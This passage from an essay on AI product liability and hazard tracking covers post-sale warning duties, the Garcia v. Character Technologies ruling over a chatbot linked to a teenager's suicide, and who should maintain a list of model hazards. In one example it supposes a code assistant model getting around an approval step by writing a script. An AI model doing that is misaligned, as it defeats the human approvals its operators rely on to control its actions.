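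In the United States, product liability law varies by state. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary, includes a duty to warn customers after a sale if a reasonable person in the seller's position would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, whether they can act on a warning, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the effort. A developer with a list of account holders can easily identify whom to warn, while the developer of an open model may be unable to. Under the Restatement, a seller generally has a duty to recall a product only if the government orders a recall or the seller has voluntarily started one.

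These rules help only if a court regards the AI as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a case go ahead on that basis. A mother had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because the mother alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its model into the app.

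The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. It suggests that a model's developer can be liable for someone else's product if the developer helped build it. It leaves open whether a developer is liable when it only publishes a model or sells access to it. The ruling could also discourage developers from helping product makers integrate their models safely, since those that help may take on more liability than those that don't.

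### Who should hold the list?

The law thus spreads responsibility along the chain but leaves no one with a complete list of hazards. Researchers disagree about who should keep one, and it is useful to compare who would learn of a new capability first with who could then act on it.

| Who holds the list | Does it learn of new capabilities early? | Can it act on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, for those its own tests reveal. Often not, for private scaffolds | Yes, for a hosted model. Hardly, for published parameters |
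| Product maker | Yes, for its own tools and setting. No, for discoveries elsewhere | Yes, but only in its own product |
| Regulator | Only if somebody reports them | Yes, for every company it supervises, but slowly |
| Shared body | Yes, if its members report what they find | No, it can only warn |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the main task to developers. If significant new information about a model's capabilities appears after release, the developer should repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards. This suits hosted models, because the developer can correct the model for all customers at once. But Anderljung and colleagues recognise that models can spread beyond the developer's reach, and they do not expect self-regulation to be enough. They therefore want regulators to have insight into development and the power to penalise companies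 or require a licence.

A regulator could not keep a detailed list alone, because nearly everything on it would have to come from others. But a regulator can pass one developer's discovery on to competing companies, which the developer has little commercial reason to do.

Hacker and Holweg put more responsibility on the company that customises the model. They want that company to test the result in its actual setting, and the developer to test the original model under general conditions. They think the developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. This is right for hazards that depend on the setting, such as a connection to a live database. It works badly for abilities in the model itself, because thousands of small companies would each have to discover the same ability.

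They accept that neither company can do this alone, and propose "federated compliance". Developers and modifiers would test the original and modified models jointly, and a new public database would record models and their modifications. The database would be particularly valuable for open models, because it could show a developer which derivatives exist. But nobody would have to act on an entry, and people who modify a model for criminal purposes would not register it. The database would also record scaffolds only if its rules covered changes that don't alter the parameters.

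Whoever controls a hazard should probably be responsible for its entries in the analysis. For the code assistant, the developer would be responsible for entries about what the model can do, such as the longest hacking task it can complete, and the customer for those about permissions, approvals and the live database. Each would have to tell the other when an entry changed. If the developer found that the model could now get around an approval step by writing a script, it would notify every account holder. If a customer connected the model to a new kind of system, it would tell the developer.

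Customers have little reason today to tell a developer what new connections they have given its model. They may want to keep their scaffold secret or fear that the developer will cut off their access. A contract could require them to report new connections in general terms, without revealing code. In return, the developer could promise to discuss safeguards before restricting an account, except in an emergency. This would not require a new law, but it would work only for hosted models, where a contract exists and the developer can enforce it.
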